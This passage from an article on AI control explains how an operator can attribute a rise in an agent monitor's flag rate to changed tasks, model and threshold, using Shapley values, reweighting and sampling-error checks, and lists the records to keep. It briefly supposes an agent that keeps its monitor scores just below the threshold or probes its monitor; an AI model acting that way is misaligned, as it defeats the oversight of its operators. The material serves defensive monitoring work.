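If the operator lowers the threshold first, it adds 0.3 points. If the operator lowers it last, it adds 0.8, because June's tasks and the new model have by then produced more actions with scores just below the old threshold. Every order adds up to the same 2.0 points, but the largest cause changes from the threshold to the tasks:

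| Change | Order: tasks, model, threshold | Order: threshold, model, tasks | Average of all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Threshold | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last column gives each change's Shapley value, a measure from game theory used to divide a group's winnings among its members. A change's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order of the changes. The threshold comes first in two of the six orders, adding 0.3 each time, and last in two, adding 0.8 each time. It comes second in the other two, adding 0.5 after the tasks and 0.3 after the model. The average is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) ÷ 6 = 0.5.

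*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) applies this method to banks' forecasts of credit losses, where the loans, the economic scenario and the models may all change between forecasts. The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of changes, but many orders share the same combinations of changes, so k changes require at most 2^k runs, which is eight for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

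An operator of AI agents can apply a new threshold to stored scores, so the eight combinations above require only four sets of agent runs, one for each pairing of tasks and model.

Mei and Lin also describe a version for changes that belong together, which averages only over orders that keep each group together. The operator could use it to divide the tasks' 0.9 points between the new mix and the harder tasks. The shares can differ from ordinary Shapley values, so the operator should choose the groups before seeing the results.

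A change's average share of the rise does not predict how far the rate would fall if the operator reversed that change. Restoring the old threshold in June would lower the rate from 3.0% to 2.2%, a fall of 0.8 points, although the threshold's average share is 0.5. Returning to the old model would lower it by 0.9 points, and returning to March's tasks by 1.3. The three reductions add up to 3.0 points, more than the whole rise, because the changes amplify one another. The average shares are suitable for reporting what caused the rise, but the effect of reversing each change is more useful for deciding what to do next.

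Averaging can also hide a warning sign. On March's tasks, lowering the threshold adds 0.3 points with either model. On June's tasks, it adds 0.5 points with the old model and 0.8 with the new one, so the new model takes 300 more actions per 100,000 that score just below the old threshold than the old model does. These may be harmless steps that are slightly unfamiliar to the monitor, but an agent that had learned to keep its scores low could produce the same pattern. The reviewer should regrade a sample of these actions too, even though the calculation attributes them to the threshold.

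### Combinations that cannot run

The method works only if every combination of changes can run and makes sense. Mei and Lin give the example of a model that depends on a particular data format, and recommend treating such linked changes as a single change.

AI monitors can have the same problem. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the cybersecurity check on Claude Opus 5 starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. A probe built for one model generally won't work on another, so an operator with a monitor like this could not pair the old monitor with the new model and would have to treat the new model and new monitor as a single change.

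A new monitor may also need information that nobody saved. Claude Code's classifier now receives information on whether a repository contains unsaved work before it evaluates a command that could discard that work. If the March records don't include this information, the operator cannot properly run March's actions through the newer classifier.

### Reweighting old cases

The operator can sometimes estimate a missing combination without running it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, do this to explain why a model performs worse in a new setting. They split the data into parts that could change separately, such as patients' ages, or vital signs given age. They estimate how the model would perform if only some of those parts had changed, then use Shapley values to divide the total drop in performance among the parts.

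To estimate each combination, Zhang and colleagues weight each old case by its kind's share of the new data divided by that kind's share of the old data. In the first step of the invented example, routine actions get a weight of 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75, and infrastructure actions get a weight of 40 ÷ 20, or 2. When the data are too complex for simple categories, they train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and calculate the weights from its predictions.

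They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to patients in the South. Its error, measured by the Brier score, was 0.0366 higher in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the increase, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages.

The researchers had deliberately removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew an age difference existed. The method detected it, but nobody knows its true share of the performance gap. When they added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap shrank by 36.6%.

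The method requires the operator to know which variables influence which others. Zhang and colleagues show that two different causal structures can produce the same loss of performance, and that the data alone may not reveal which is right. For example, if an AI agent's sessions with more flags also contain more infrastructure commands, the infrastructure work may have caused the flags, or the agent may have turned to infrastructure commands after the monitor blocked its first approach. Classifying tasks by the user's request, as in the earlier tests for changed inputs, avoids this confusion.

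The old data must also contain enough of each kind of work. If database migrations grew from 0.1% of actions in March to 10% in June, each of March's 100 migration actions would count 100 times. At a flag rate of 3%, the estimate for a tenth of June's work would rest on about three flags. If March had no migrations, reweighting could not help, and the operator would have to run the old model on the new tasks.

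### Sampling error and the remainder

Small shares are the least certain. The 0.1 points attributed to harder tasks is the difference between 1.6% and 1.5%, and chance affects both figures. With 100,000 actions a month, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 points, which gives a 95% range from about −0.03 to 0.23. That range includes zero, so June's tasks may not have been harder. The operator would need about ten times as many actions to reduce the standard error to 0.02 points.

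The 100 extra confirmed actions also amount to 0.1 points, but the evidence for them is much stronger if the reviewer regrades every flag, because the comparison is then between counts of 20 and 120. The standard error of their difference is about 12, so the 95% range is roughly 77 to 123. Subtracting 0.5 points from 0.6 without counting the confirmed flags would give a range that includes zero, because the result would still contain all the chance variation in harmless flags.

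Mistakes by the reviewer are unlikely to explain the difference either. If all 20 of the old model's confirmed flags were mistakes, the reviewer's error rate would be 20 in 1,600. The same rate would produce about 28 mistakes among the new model's 2,200 flags, leaving 92 of its confirmed flags unexplained. This estimate assumes the reviewer understands both models' work equally well, which is another reason for people to read the actions.

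Clustering can weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose the old model's 20 confirmed actions came from one session and the new model's 120 came from six. The comparison is then between one session and six. If the two models were equally likely to produce such a session, the new model would produce at least six of the seven about 6% of the time. The operator should still investigate, because a session with 20 confirmed harmful actions is serious whichever model produced it.

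The operator should not assign a cause to the unexplained part of a rise just because no other explanation is left. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), which is about credit risk models, first tests whether a change in the population explains a model's decline and attributes the rest to the model itself. In AI control, an operator who followed the same rule could mistake sampling error, a logging fault or an overly broad task category for evidence that an agent is testing its monitor.

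Deciding in advance how large a remainder deserves attention also helps. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method for finding groups of cases in which a model has become much worse. An expert first sets the smallest group size and the smallest change that would matter. An operator could similarly set a low limit for confirmed harmful actions and a much higher one for flags the reviewer has cleared.

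### Records to keep

Most of this calculation is impossible unless the operator started saving the right records before the rise. In the example, the operator needs:

- **Raw scores for every action, including unflagged ones.** A log that contains only flags cannot show how many March actions the lower threshold would have caught.
- **Working copies of the old model and monitor, with their instructions.**
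- **Every threshold, with the time it took effect.** If the threshold changed partway through a month, a single monthly rate would mix two settings.
- **Everything the monitor read, including anything it looked up itself.** According to OpenAI, Codex's reviewer occasionally makes its own read-only checks to gather missing context, and a later replay could give a different decision if those results had changed.
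- **The history of denials in order.** Each entry should include the reason the agent received and what it did next.

The log should also record which component stopped each action. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both appear as a "refusal", and that a separate field identifies the classifier responsible. An operator who saved only the field containing "refusal" would count both as flags.

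Even a recorded reason can be wrong. During one outage, a service that OpenAI uses to limit request rates failed, and Codex rejected ordinary requests as if users had sent too many. Recording the health of each service alongside its decisions would help the operator recognise such cases.

Summary figures cannot replace these records. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave its sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or denies these requests, how much delay the review adds, how often users override the reviewer and which commands are often flagged. These figures can show a rise and suggest where to look, but nobody can run them through an older monitor.

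Comparing June with March also requires keeping records for at least three months, which privacy rules may not allow. A company could ask permission to keep a random sample of each month's sessions. A sample of 10,000 March actions would contain about 100 flags. If flags were independent, that would be enough to estimate the 1.0% rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect the rise to 3.0%, but not to measure a cause's 0.1-point share of it.
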